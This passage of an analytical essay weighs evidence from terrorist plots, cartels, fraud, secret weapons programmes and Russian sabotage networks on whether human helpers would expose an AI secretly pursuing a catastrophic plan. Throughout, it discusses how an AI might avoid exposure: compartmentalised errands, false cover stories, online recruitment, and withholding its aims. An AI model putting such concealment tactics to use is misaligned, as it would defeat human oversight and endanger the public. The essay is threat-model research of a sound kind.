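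Strom and colleagues' "large group" category consists of 23 plots by al-Qaeda and its allies and two by the Animal Liberation Front, most of which were actually the work of small teams. These plots reached execution more often (20 percent) than those by small groups (about 11 percent), so even in this study the risk of failure doesn't rise steadily with size. The sample is also small. Ten of 35 lone plots reached execution, compared with 8 of 51 group plots, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven.

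A fairer test would leave out property crimes and account for differences in targets and weapons. Jensen and colleagues come close with a statistical model of violent plots that has 1,532 entries, one for each person in each plot. Acting alone made no clear difference to success, but perpetrators who tried to recruit others had 82 percent lower odds of success. If 30 percent of plots without recruitment succeeded, about 7 percent of those with it would. Each tie to another criminal extremist, however, raised the odds of success by about a quarter.

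Plotters therefore seem to benefit from people they already know, while looking for new people is dangerous. This puts an AI that has to start with strangers at a disadvantage. However, the estimate may exaggerate the danger, because investigators usually learn more about whom a plotter approached when they have foiled the plot.

### People, preparations and talk

START suggests that groups may do well because they can divide up the preparatory acts an attack needs, so that no one member attracts much attention, while a lone plotter has to perform all of them. START calls this largely conjecture. The explanation also depends on groups needing no more preparation than individuals, but in practice plots with more people tend to involve more preparation.

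The conjecture matters here because an AI could give each of its helpers a single errand. If dividing the work hides the scheme, adding helpers might reduce the risk of exposure, at least until one of them noticed something wrong. But START's data can't show this without separating the violent plots from the arson attacks.

The fall in success from 68 to 23.5 percent as preparatory acts increase is probably weaker evidence than it looks that preparation exposes a plot. Most of the acts that START counted appear in indictments, and the police can record many more of them if they discover a plot early and watch it for months. In those cases, exposure leads to a longer list of known acts.

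The police often wait before stopping a plot. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), by the political scientist Martha Crenshaw and others, covers 121 plots since 1993. Among the 114 with enough information, the authorities discovered 61 when the plotters had only communicated their intentions. They let 26 of these continue until the plotters had a plan or were about to attack, probably to collect enough evidence for a prosecution. In most of the 12 that reached the final stage, undercover officers had supplied weapons that didn't work.

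Property crimes are another reason to doubt that plots are exposed mainly by the preparation they require. According to Jensen and colleagues, people who attack property are especially likely to scout the target, test its security and assemble their own devices. A shooting often requires little more than a gun and an address. Yet the police foil property crimes much less often, and Strom and colleagues mention that investigators give such attacks lower priority. Preparation seems to expose a plot mainly when somebody is looking for it.

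Talking about a plot appears to matter more to its exposure than preparation or the number of participants. In START's 2017 brief, the authorities discovered 61 plots because the plotters communicated their intent, 13 while the plotters were acquiring what they needed and one while they were training. Jensen and colleagues likewise found that perpetrators who expressed a threat beforehand had 79 percent lower odds of success. People talk to recruit, boast or justify themselves, and some of those they tell report them to the police.

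An AI might have no such urge and would have little reason to tell an unwitting helper what the work was for. The most common way of discovering a terrorist plot might therefore rarely expose an AI's plan. The exception would be a plan that needed committed supporters, because the AI would have to tell them something about its aims.

A count of participants can mislead, because a single participant may have confided in several people, one of them an FBI informant. Two thirds of the plots in the 2017 brief involved only one person, but START classified just 14 percent as the work of true "lone wolves", meaning people who had no outside guidance or face-to-face contact with supposed comrades. Of the plotters classed as definite or possible lone wolves, 63 percent had some success, compared with about 21 percent of all plots. The comparison is partly circular, since a plotter who confides in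 an informant posing as a comrade no longer counts as a lone wolf.

*Jihadist Terrorism in the United States*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, has a similar result. Over the past 20 years, 4 of the 23 jihadist plots that involved direct contact with a foreign terrorist organisation led to attacks, compared with 43 of the 106 without such contact. The researchers think that contact with known terrorists makes detection more likely because intelligence agencies already watch those terrorists. Contact with an AI would carry a comparable risk of detection only if somebody was watching the AI's messages.

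### Informants, bystanders and accomplices

In *The Plots that Failed* (2011), Dahl studied 176 unsuccessful plots against Americans at home and abroad between 1987 and 2010. The authorities thwarted 89 of the domestic plots, 66 of them at least partly through informants, undercover agents or tips from the public. Interception of calls, emails and online activity played a part in only 11. Dahl concludes that ordinary police work and precise reports from people matter more than clever analysis of scattered data.

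Dahl acknowledges that a study of failed plots alone can't show what makes plots fail. Informants and tips may have been just as common in plots that succeeded. The model by Jensen and colleagues includes successful plots and gives his conclusion some support. In that model, an informant and a bystander's tip were each associated with more than 90 percent lower odds of success.

The plot against the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey shows how a bystander can act as a tripwire. In January 2006, the plotters asked an electronics shop to copy a video of their training onto DVD. The clerk saw men chanting and firing what he took for automatic rifles. Unsure whether it was serious, he went home and told his family, and decided that the question was "not my job or decision to make". The next day he told his managers and called the police. The FBI then put two informants in the group and watched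 it for 15 months before making arrests.

The clerk was an unwitting helper who became suspicious and reported his suspicions, and the police acted, as the tripwire argument requires. But the plotters had handed him the evidence, and he would have had nothing to report if the video he copied had shown only an empty warehouse.

People inside a plot report it much less often than outsiders do. Among the foiled mass-casualty plots in Jensen and colleagues' data, about 33 percent were exposed by a tip from the community, 25 percent by informants or undercover agents, and 10 percent by family or friends. Only about 4 percent were exposed by a member of the group. Some of this gap arises because many plots involved only one person, so there were no other members to report them. But we would also expect this pattern if people who knowingly help with a plot have strong reasons to keep quiet.

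The police relied less on the public in the 121 jihadist plots. Surveillance was the main way of stopping 36 percent of the foiled plots, informants 29 percent, tips from the community 14 percent and tips from families 3 percent. Jensen and colleagues also found that informants and undercover agents were much more common in cases linked to global jihadism than in cases linked to domestic extremists. These results depend on where the police chose to look, and after 2001 they put enormous effort into finding jihadists. The authorities wholly or partly foiled 82 percent of the jihadist plots.

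The newest count, in *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (Zoschak and Keneally, 2026), gives a lower figure. Zoschak and Keneally recorded 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots in 2025, so 47 percent of cases ended before an attack. They excluded property crime and between 100 and 500 school threats about which they knew too little. If 100 of those threats were real plots that someone stopped, the share would rise to 78 percent, close to what Strom and colleagues found. The share of plots that fail depends heavily on how much planning researchers require before they count a case as a plot.

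Recent cases add little about group size because nearly all were the work of individuals. The 74 incidents of 2025 involved 92 suspects, at least 16 of them in just two incidents: an alleged plot by five people in Michigan, which the authorities disrupted, and an attack on an immigration detention centre in Texas, in which 11 people allegedly took part. *Global Terrorism Threat Assessment 2026* (Byman, Margolis and colleagues, 2026) also describes the threat within the United States as coming mainly from lone actors and loose networks.

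Better data may be slow to arrive. *Failure to Protect* (2026), a report from the US Senate's homeland security committee (HSGAC), calls on the government to restore funding to the University of Maryland's database of terrorism and targeted violence.

### Price-fixing cartels

A cartel, in which competing firms secretly agree on prices or divide up customers, resembles an AI's long-running project more than a terrorist plot does. A terrorist plot usually needs secrecy only until the attack, while a cartel needs it for as long as the profits last. A cartel also has several participants by definition, and they have to keep dealing with one another.

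*Price Fixing* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991) gives the classic estimate of how often the authorities catch cartels. It used 184 cases that the US government brought between 1961 and 1988, and modelled the starts and ends of cartels as Poisson processes, as Grimes later did with leaks. It estimated from how long the cartels had lasted that the chance of getting caught in a given year was at most 13 to 17 percent. *Cartels* (Combe, Monnier and Legal, 2008) applied the method to cases in the European Union and got about 13 percent.

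The words "at most" matter because the sample contains only cartels that the authorities caught. Suppose that each year they catch 3 out of every 100 cartels, while another 13 break up undetected because the members quarrel or the market changes. The cartels that get caught will have lasted about six years on average, the same as if the authorities had caught 16 out of 100 each year. Durations alone therefore can't show whether the authorities catch many cartels or most break up on their own.

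Later researchers have tried to estimate how many cartels are never discovered. Ormosi (2014), in *A Tip of the Iceberg?*, used a method ecologists use to count animals. If they catch, mark and release 50 fish in a lake, and 10 of the next 50 they catch have marks, the lake probably holds about 250. Ormosi treated firms that the European Commission had caught more than once as the marked fish, and estimated that the authorities discover fewer than a fifth of the firms in cartels. The method works less well if a conviction makes firms more careful or makes regulators watch them more closely, though economists can correct for some of these effects.

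Authorities can also change how often participants come forward. In 1993 the US Department of Justice strengthened its leniency programme, so that the first firm to confess before an investigation began would automatically escape prosecution, along with employees who cooperated. Each member of a cartel now had to worry that another would confess first, and applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

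In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) examined two decades of US cases from before and after this change. The number of cartels discovered soon rose and then fell below its earlier level, as we would expect if the authorities first caught more of the existing cartels and firms then formed fewer new ones. Miller estimates that the detection rate rose by 62 percent and cartel formation fell by 59 percent. These estimates depend on the model, since nobody observes undiscovered cartels. Firms also sometimes confess to cartels that have already collapsed, which helps prosecutors but doesn't stop an active cartel.

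The same offer might work on helpers who knowingly broke the law for an AI. They would have more reason to come forward if the first to confess went free, and governments could arrange this in advance. But helpers will fear that someone else will confess first only if they know there are others, and those hired separately might not. An amnesty also gives no reason to come forward to people who don't realise they have done anything wrong.

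### Fraud at work

Fraud by employees is far more common than terrorism or price-fixing, and there is strong evidence that tips expose it. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, regularly asks its members about cases they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2024* covers 1,921 cases from around the world. Tips uncovered 43 percent of them, about three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. Slightly more than half of the tips came from employees and most of the rest from outsiders such as customers and suppliers. A typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone discovered it.

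Workplaces are unusually good at producing tips because colleagues see each other every day, know what normal paperwork looks like and often have a hotline to call. Someone who works alone for an AI and has never met the employer has none of these advantages. Workplace fraud might be a better comparison for a scheme in which an AI persuades one person inside a real laboratory to help it, since that person's colleagues would have the same chance to notice as a dishonest bookkeeper's colleagues.

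The 43 percent is a share of detected frauds, so it doesn't measure how many frauds escape notice. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) studied this question for large American companies in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients came under much closer scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their own honesty. The researchers compared the frauds that surfaced at these companies with those at other firms, and estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times.

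This kind of evidence offers the best available estimate of how many schemes go undetected, because the extra scrutiny fell on the guilty and the innocent alike. No similar accident has let researchers count undiscovered terrorist plots. If frauds that involve many people and leave a paper trail go undetected two thirds of the time, it would be unwise to assume that an AI's plan would be exposed simply because it had many helpers.

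### From cases to a chance per helper

Comparing lone plotters with groups can't give a usable value of p, because a group's size is too closely tied to its competence, its target and the attention it gets from the police. If we assume that the groups studied by Strom and colleagues had four members on average, the gap between their success rate and that of lone plotters implies that each extra member adds about an 18 percent chance of exposure. START's figures would imply a negative chance, which is impossible.

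Reports by insiders give a more direct estimate of p. In the data of Jensen and colleagues, a group member exposed 4 percent of foiled mass-casualty plots, or about 18 plots. Suppose that 300 of their 674 mass-casualty plots involved groups, with an average of three members each. Then about 18 of 900 people reported, which makes p about 2 percent per person over the whole course of a plot. At this rate, a plan with 35 independent witting helpers would be more likely than not to produce a report. The number and size of the groups are invented, and doubling the number of people would halve p.

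A similar calculation gives a yearly rate for cartels. If ten people know about a typical cartel and it has a 15 percent chance of being caught each year, each person contributes a chance of about 1.6 percent a year. If the true yearly chance is only 3 percent, as in the example of the quarrelsome cartels, each person contributes 0.3 percent, still about twelve times the highest rate in Grimes's three cases. The difference is partly because customers and regulators also expose cartels, and the calculation wrongly counts those discoveries as the participants' doing.

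Both estimates concern people who know they are involved in a crime. These records provide almost no basis for a similar estimate for unwitting helpers, because researchers count only the plotters. The clerk in the Fort Dix case is in the record because he called the police. Other plotters also bought supplies, rented vehicles and had things delivered, but nobody has counted the people who helped them without noticing anything.

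## Secret weapons programmes and helpers who did not know the purpose

Histories of large secret projects cover the whole workforce, including the unwitting helpers whom records of plots leave out. The best-known of these projects are the American atomic bomb project and the Soviet germ-weapons programme. The plots behind a Japanese sect's nerve-gas attack and a murder at a Malaysian airport involved far fewer people and no comparable secret industry.

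| Case | People | What most of them knew | How long secrecy held | Who broke it | Did anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About 500,000 over three years | Their own task | Less than a year from Soviet intelligence; until August 1945 from the public | A few insiders who spied | The Soviet Union used the secrets and had no wish to stop the project |
| Biopreparat | Thousands of scientists and technicians; tens of thousands with other staff | Their own part, or a civilian cover story | About 17 years | Senior scientists who defected | Western leaders applied pressure; Russia announced an end in 1992 |
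| Aum Shinrikyo | A small group in a sect of about 10,000 in Japan | Little or nothing about the weapon | Warnings began 11 months before the Tokyo attack | Lawyers, neighbours, an anonymous writer, a newspaper | Police prepared raids, too late |
| Killing of Kim Jong-nam | Two women and at least four organisers | By the women's account, that it was a prank | Until the attack | Nobody beforehand | Police arrested the women afterwards |

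### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, employed 125,310 people at its peak in 1944. Many stayed only briefly, and at the Hanford building site in Washington state about a fifth of the workers left every month. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates from personnel records that about half a million people, or one American in 250, had worked on the project by August 1945. Keeping the project secret therefore depended on hundreds of thousands of former employees as well as the current ones.

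The Army tried to ensure that few of these people had anything important to reveal. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes rules that limited each person to the information the job required and barred small teams from discussing one another's work. Most workers did not know exactly what their plant made, and officials at one plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, gave workers a plausible but false explanation. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, many people learned what they had been working on only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

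Workers on the atomic bomb project still talked. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Aftergood, 2014), citing the project's declassified official history, reports that security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information from September 1943 onward. Most seem to have been careless, and some did not come from employees. For example, several Protestant clergymen in the South alarmed investigators by preaching about the energy in uranium, which they had read about in a Bible college's pamphlet.

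If a different worker caused each of the 1,500 cases, about 0.3 percent of the half-million workers leaked something. At that rate, a project with 231 workers would have an even chance of at least one leak. The true share could be lower, because of people like the clergymen, or higher, because security officers can't have heard every careless remark.

None of these leaks stopped the project or made its purpose public. In late 1943, newspapers in Tennessee quoted the head of the state's draft service on secret production of a weapon that might end the war. The government's Office of Censorship, which relied on editors' voluntary cooperation, had the story withdrawn before it spread far.

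In *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, Wellerstein (2013) singles out a March 1944 article in the Cleveland Press. The writer, who had been on holiday in New Mexico, named the secret town of Los Alamos, where scientists were designing the bomb. He identified J. Robert Oppenheimer as their director and mentioned reports of tremendous explosions. He also repeated a rumour that Oppenheimer was building a beam to stop aircraft engines. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, blocked further stories. He considered having the writer drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned the man was in his sixties.

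Germany appears to have learned nothing from such clues. In early 1945, German intelligence sent a list of questions about atomic research to a supposed agent in the United States whose radio the FBI controlled. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, considers the questions so basic that their writer must have known very little. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov had worked out in 1942 that the Americans must have an atomic project, because they had stopped publishing on the subject. He needed no informer because he knew the field well enough to notice the missing publications. A helper's odd story about an AI's project would likewise be much more useful to a listener who could tell what the equipment was for.

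Soviet intelligence also had spies at Los Alamos. *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (Gibson, 2025) names four: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass and the technician Oscar Seborer. Wellerstein puts the Los Alamos workforce at a couple of thousand at most, so these four were about 0.2 percent of it. Turnover would lower that figure, and any undiscovered spies would raise it.

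American investigators didn't learn of the spying at Los Alamos until the late summer of 1945. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) describes how the project's official history, written in 1944, wrongly concluded that prompt action had kept spies from passing on any substantial amount of information. Seborer's role became public only in 2019, so the count of known leakers was wrong for more than seventy years, even though this is one of the most closely studied secret projects in history.

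The spies gave their information to a government that wanted its own bomb and had no reason to interfere with the American one. Nobody else was well placed to stop the project either, because the police, the courts and the press all supported the planners or were willing to defer to them. When Congressman Albert Engel heard rumours of waste in early 1945 and threatened to oppose the funding, the Secretary of War and a fellow congressman dissuaded him by promising him a visit to the project.

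Secrecy also hindered the work, though participants disagreed about how much. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress that keeping scientists apart had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. Groves thought it made them more efficient, because they stuck to their own jobs. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman recalls that staff at Oak Ridge, who did not know what their material could do, were handling it in a way that might have caused a fatal accident. An officer wanted him to give them safety rules without the reasons, but Feynman answered that people could not follow such rules unless they understood them. An AI that kept its helpers ignorant would also have to choose whether to explain the work whenever it was dangerous or went wrong, and each explanation would give the helpers more reason for suspicion.

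### Biopreparat

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, and at about the same time it began a large new programme to develop them. Nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on the weapons under civilian cover, in addition to five military facilities, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Many of them belonged to Biopreparat, which was supposedly a pharmaceutical organisation. Biopreparat had several thousand scientists and technicians, according to Wright (2001) in *Vladimir Pasechnik*, and counts that include other staff run to tens of thousands. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* notes that the civilian institutes also did some genuine civilian research, so an employee who saw only that research would have had no reason for suspicion.

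The full scale of the programme stayed secret until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He described an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Ken Alibek also defected, in 1992. Slides from the University of Maryland (2013) list Pasechnik as the director of one of Biopreparat's four major research institutes and Alibek as the deputy director of Biopreparat.

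Thousands of people who had less to tell kept quiet or went unheard for 17 years. For a secret kept that long, Grimes's method gives each person a yearly chance of exposing it of about 8 in a million if 5,000 people shared it, and 1.4 in a million if 30,000 did. The second figure is about a third of the lowest in his own three cases. Neither figure should be taken literally, because nobody knows how many of the staff understood enough to expose anything.

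Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about the most important decisions. They still learned about some of the programme's plans and results because military scientists let things slip while working or relaxing with them. Information therefore passed between groups that were meant to be kept separate, but for years it stayed among people inside the programme. After the Soviet Union collapsed, some of the civilians who had stayed in Russia began to publish accounts of their work. According to Zilinskas, the military officers who ran the programme have never spoken about it except to deny that it existed or that it was meant for attack.

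Fear and distance probably explain some of the silence. A Soviet scientist who objected to the work couldn't safely report it to the local police, because the state ran both the weapons programme and the police. Pasechnik had to reach another country before he could speak out safely. Someone hired by an AI in a democracy could report a scheme with a phone call.

But a programme managed by an AI would have no human manager like Pasechnik who could defect. If Biopreparat had been run that way, Western governments might have had to work out what the programme was doing from the accounts of laboratory assistants and drivers.

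The response to the exposure was slow. Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to open the facilities to inspection, according to CounterVortex's *Biopreparat*. Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992 and admitted that it had broken the treaty. By then more than two years had passed and the Soviet Union no longer existed, so it is hard to say how much the defectors contributed to this decision. Zilinskas believes that parts of the programme continue in Russia.

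The Soviet Union's earlier germ-weapons programme had also become public, with little effect. In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said in a speech that his country was "fully prepared" to use poison gas and bacteria against an enemy that used them first. Western newspapers reported the speech, which Soviet leaders considered a gross indiscretion. Zilinskas still finds that Western intelligence agencies knew very little about the programme between the wars.

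### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a religious sect that Shoko Asahara founded in Japan in 1987, had no state protecting it. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Only a small group had worked on the weapon, but many outsiders had come across signs of it.

Lawyers acting for the sect's victims say they gave Asahara's statements about using sarin to the police in Kanagawa prefecture in April 1994. On 27 June, the sect released sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring more than 600. In July, people living near the sect's compound by Mount Fuji complained of a strange smell. An anonymous document also circulated, and according to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan, its author seemed to know both chemistry and the inner life of the sect. In November, a soil sample from near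 the compound contained traces of sarin. The Yomiuri Shimbun, one of Japan's main newspapers, reported this on its front page on 1 January 1995.

The police still had not searched the compound when the sect attacked Tokyo eleven weeks later. In Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to 'go on the offensive'*, Kakimi, a former National Police Agency official, says he still wonders whether the police could have decided sooner and feels responsible for their indecision. Critics also think the police were reluctant to treat a religious organisation like any other suspect.

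Another difficulty was that each Japanese prefecture has its own police force. The lawyers went to the Kanagawa police, the first gas attack took place in Nagano, and the compound was in Yamanashi. According to the lawyers, the Nagano police had no information about the sect, so they could not connect it with the deaths in Matsumoto. An AI's helpers might be scattered across several countries, and each report might look trivial to the police force that received it.

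People outside Aum produced at least four separate warnings: the lawyers' report, the neighbours' complaints, the anonymous document and the soil sample. If each had independently had a 0.5 chance of stopping the sect, as in the technician's case, all four would have failed only about 6 percent of the time. They more likely failed together because the same hesitation and divided responsibility affected all of them. Similarly, one good cover story can keep many helpers from raising the alarm.

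When the police did prepare to act, they may have brought the attack forward. They were planning raids in March 1995, and Asahara found out on 18 March, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. The attack came two days later and is commonly explained as an attempt to confuse the police. Exposure is most useful before a planner has a working weapon, because after that, an investigation the planner can detect may give it a reason to attack sooner.

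Many of the sect's members stayed loyal out of belief, and those who wavered faced the threat of violence. The sect kidnapped people who tried to leave and killed dissidents. In December 1994 it murdered a businessman whom it suspected, on poor grounds, of spying for the police, according to a list of its crimes from the International Cultic Studies Association (ICSA). An AI could threaten people through a screen, but it would need violent helpers to carry out the threats, and those helpers would themselves know a great deal.

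Violence also drew attention to the sect. In February 1995, members abducted another member's brother, hoping to get money from him, and he died. His disappearance led the police and the press to the sect within weeks. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) traces the sect's murders, kidnappings and burglaries back almost to the date of its legal recognition. The police therefore had many chances to investigate it without knowing anything about chemical weapons.

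### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

On 13 February 2017, two women approached Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, in an airport terminal in Kuala Lumpur and smeared a nerve agent on his face. He died soon afterwards. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, said they had thought it was a prank for a television show. They also said they had been paid for it, according to the German broadcaster DW. Euronews (2019) reported that four North Korean suspects left Malaysia the same day.

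If their account is true, two women carried out the decisive step of a murder and had nothing to report until it was over. Each knew her whole task, which seemed silly but harmless. A false purpose hid the plot from them, as compartmentalisation usually would.

No court decided whether the women were telling the truth. In March 2019, prosecutors dropped the murder charge against Aisyah without giving a reason, and DW's *Indonesian freed in Kim Jong Nam murder trial* (2019) notes that this was not an acquittal. Huong pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of "causing injury" and left prison that May. The Oman Observer's *Vietnamese woman in Kim Jong Nam murder case freed* says that prosecutors dropped Aisyah's charge after diplomatic pressure, and Lowy Institute's *Making a murderer* also describes negotiations behind the scenes. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of what either woman knew.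 Their behaviour fits their story fairly well, since airport cameras filmed them and they were still in Malaysia when police arrested them, whereas the men they accused had left.

This is the closest real case to Yudkowsky's sketch, in which one unwitting person does a short task for an AI. It makes the human part of his sketch more believable, although the women said they had dealt with North Korean agents, not a voice on a screen. It is much weaker evidence about a plan that takes months, because a prank is over in seconds, whereas someone who runs unfamiliar equipment every day has time to wonder about it, look things up and ask a friend.

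### Which protections an AI could copy

An AI hiding from every government would lack the state protection that both weapons programmes had. Aum also lacked it and produced several serious warnings within a year, so the sect is the better comparison for such an AI. The Manhattan Project is a better comparison for an AI that has already won over a government or is working inside one.

An AI would also struggle to create shared belief quickly. According to the Manhattan Project's official history, workers kept quiet largely out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front. Strangers working for money would have no such cause unless the AI invented one.

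Keeping helpers ignorant would be much easier for an AI, because it would choose what to tell each person. But the workers at Oak Ridge knew they were doing secret work for the war, which explained the guards, the fences and the questions nobody would answer. A private employer who behaved the same way in peacetime would make people curious. People in Santa Fe knew there was a scientific project at Los Alamos, and one local man thought they had lost interest after a few months without learning more. They might have been less patient if they had not known that the Army was in charge. An AI without a war or an army to explain the secrecy would need jobs that look ordinary from beginning to end, and it is uncertain how much of a catastrophic plan could consist of such jobs.

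### Why the cases give no rate

In all four cases, the planners did most of what they set out to do before anyone stopped them, but these cases are a poor guide to how often secret schemes succeed. Even if these four were a random sample, a true success rate of 47 percent would produce four successes about one time in twenty.

These cases are not a random sample. The Manhattan Project is famous because it worked and the American government then announced it. People know about Biopreparat because Pasechnik and Alibek defected, and a similar programme without defectors would be missing from the history books. The plot against Kim Jong-nam became news because he died. If one of the women had become suspicious and gone to the police a week earlier, the police might have dismissed her story as absurd, or it might have filled a few lines in a Malaysian newspaper.

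The number of helpers who kept silent is also too small in some cases, and too uncertain in others, to show how likely helpers are to expose a scheme. If each of the two women had an even chance of exposing the plot, both would still have stayed silent one time in four. For Biopreparat, the estimated chance per person changes sixfold depending on whether 5,000 or 30,000 people shared the secret. For the Manhattan Project, the rate depends on what counts as exposure. There were about 1,500 leaks if careless talk is enough, a handful of spies if a foreign government has to learn something useful, and no cases if somebody has to stop the work.

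Aum is the clearest example of how fame distorts the sample. If fifty sects had tried to make a chemical weapon and neighbours' complaints had led the police to stop forty-nine, most of those forty-nine would be obscure criminal cases, and everybody would still study Aum.

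## Saboteurs recruited online by a distant handler

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, people working for its intelligence services have paid strangers across Europe to burn warehouses, mail incendiary parcels and deface monuments. The handlers usually find them through messaging apps and direct them from abroad, often without meeting them. Moscow denies the accusations. The campaign is the closest large-scale human parallel to an AI that hires helpers online.

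*Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) links online recruitment to European governments' expulsion of hundreds of Russian officers after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia still had targets in those countries but few people of its own to reach them. An AI without a body is in roughly the same position.

In one of the best-known cases, on 20 March 2024, three people in their twenties set fire to an east London warehouse containing aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine, and filmed the blaze. The video went to Dylan Earl, a petty criminal of about their age, who had got the job through Telegram channels linked to the Russian mercenary group Wagner. According to the British investigation, the three who lit the fire didn't know they were working for Russia. They obviously knew that arson was a crime, so they were an intermediate case, helpers who know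 a job is illegal but don't know its purpose. Earl was due £9,000, but his handlers paid him less because he hadn't waited for their final confirmation, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026).

### How many attacks the authorities stopped

The think tank GLOBSEC and the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism counted 110 incidents in Europe between January 2022 and July 2025 and identified 131 perpetrators. Saboteurs carried out 89 of the incidents and the authorities foiled the other 21, according to *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe* (Vlasenko, 2025).

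By these figures, the authorities stopped only 19 percent of the attacks, compared with about 80 percent of the American terrorist plots that Strom and colleagues studied. But the researchers think the true number of foiled plots is "significantly higher", because intelligence services don't always disclose them. The public can see a shopping centre burn, but hears about an arrest that prevented a fire only if the authorities announce it. Poland's Internal Security Agency, known as ABW, says it could publish only some of its counterintelligence work, mainly cases that reached the courts. It dealt with most operations in other ways, such as expelling people or refusing them entry.

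Officials describe a much higher rate of success in stopping plots. According to The Moscow Times, the Financial Times reported that the authorities had thwarted more of these plots than the saboteurs had carried out. ABW says it prevented "numerous acts of sabotage" but gives no total. If the Financial Times is right and 89 attacks succeeded, the authorities must have foiled at least 69 plots that the researchers didn't know about. That is plausible, but nobody outside the services can check it, and the services have an interest in looking effective.

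Some successful attacks are also missing from the count, because a fire may look like an accident or an ordinary crime. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (February 2026) raises the totals to 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators. Of the 41 additional incidents, 29 took place during the period of the first count, which therefore missed at least a fifth of the incidents now known from those years. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone and rarely identified who was responsible. If Russia was behind even a tenth of them, that would be 32 incidents, about twice as many as the dataset contains for Germany over four years.

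The dataset is missing undisclosed arrests, which makes the saboteurs look more successful than they were, but it is also missing any unexplained fires they set, which has the opposite effect. Either error could be larger, so the dataset can't be used to estimate how often plots of this kind fail.

### Who took the jobs

About 95 percent of the 172 perpetrators had no formal ties to Russian intelligence, according to ICCT. Nearly all of them wanted money. Handlers often began with a simple task for a very small sum, then offered more money for more serious work. The first job gives a recruit little to report. By the time the handler asks for arson, the recruit may already have broken the law and have a reason to avoid the police.

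Recruits differed in what they knew. ICCT found that 26 of them (15 percent) were clearly pro-Kremlin, and that all but one of these knew they were working for Russian intelligence. Many of the youngest recruits, who included eleven people under 18, didn't know the true client. ICCT puts Earl's group among the pro-Kremlin recruits, but the three who lit the London fire apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Some of the people ICCT counts as fully witting may therefore not have been.

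Roughly 90 percent of the perpetrators acted with at least one other person, so the image of a lone, single-use agent is mostly wrong. Friends often recruited friends. Earl, for example, brought in four other young men. A handler who persuades one stranger may therefore gain several helpers who trust each other and have better reasons to keep quiet than people who answered an advertisement separately.

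In *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, Schuurman (2026) examined 145 people who took part in sabotage, arson and similar operations. More than a third joined several operations, and more than a quarter worked in several countries. Evidently the repeat recruits did at least one job without anyone stopping them and then agreed to another.

However, repeat work is more common among identified saboteurs than among all recruits, because each job gives investigators another chance to identify the person. Suppose that a fifth of recruits do three jobs and the rest do one, and that each job carries a 20 percent chance of eventually being identified. Investigators will identify 49 percent of those who do three jobs and 20 percent of the others, so repeat workers will make up 38 percent of those identified, almost twice their share of all recruits.

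Both datasets leave out the people who would tell us most about the tripwire argument, as do the records of terrorist plots. These are the people who ignored an advertisement for suspicious work, turned the job down after hearing the details, or took some money and did nothing.

### How cases came to light

Public accounts of the campaign tend to describe the arrest but not the first clue. The case of Luis Alfonso Murillo Diosa, a former Colombian soldier, is typical. In early 2024 he was looking for a way to join the Ukrainian army when a recruiter calling himself "Dios" contacted him through a Facebook group. DW's *Cuban dance teacher ordered EU sabotage attacks from Russia* (2026) identifies the recruiter as Oemis Romagoza Durruthy, who taught Latin dance in northern Russia.

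Romagoza arranged Murillo's travel and lodging remotely. In July 2024, he sent Murillo to Bucharest to photograph a waste-processing plant and an oil well and then set them on fire, according to UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia*. Romanian authorities detained Murillo near the plant after he took the photographs. He told them he hadn't intended to start a fire and didn't know who employed him. A court sentenced him to six years in prison for attempted sabotage.

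If Murillo was telling the truth, he would have refused the decisive step, but he hadn't reported the job to anyone. Defendants, though, have an obvious reason to deny that they meant to go through with a crime. UNITED24 Media doesn't explain what led the authorities to him, so we can't tell from this case whether a bystander, a guard or an intelligence service raised the alarm.

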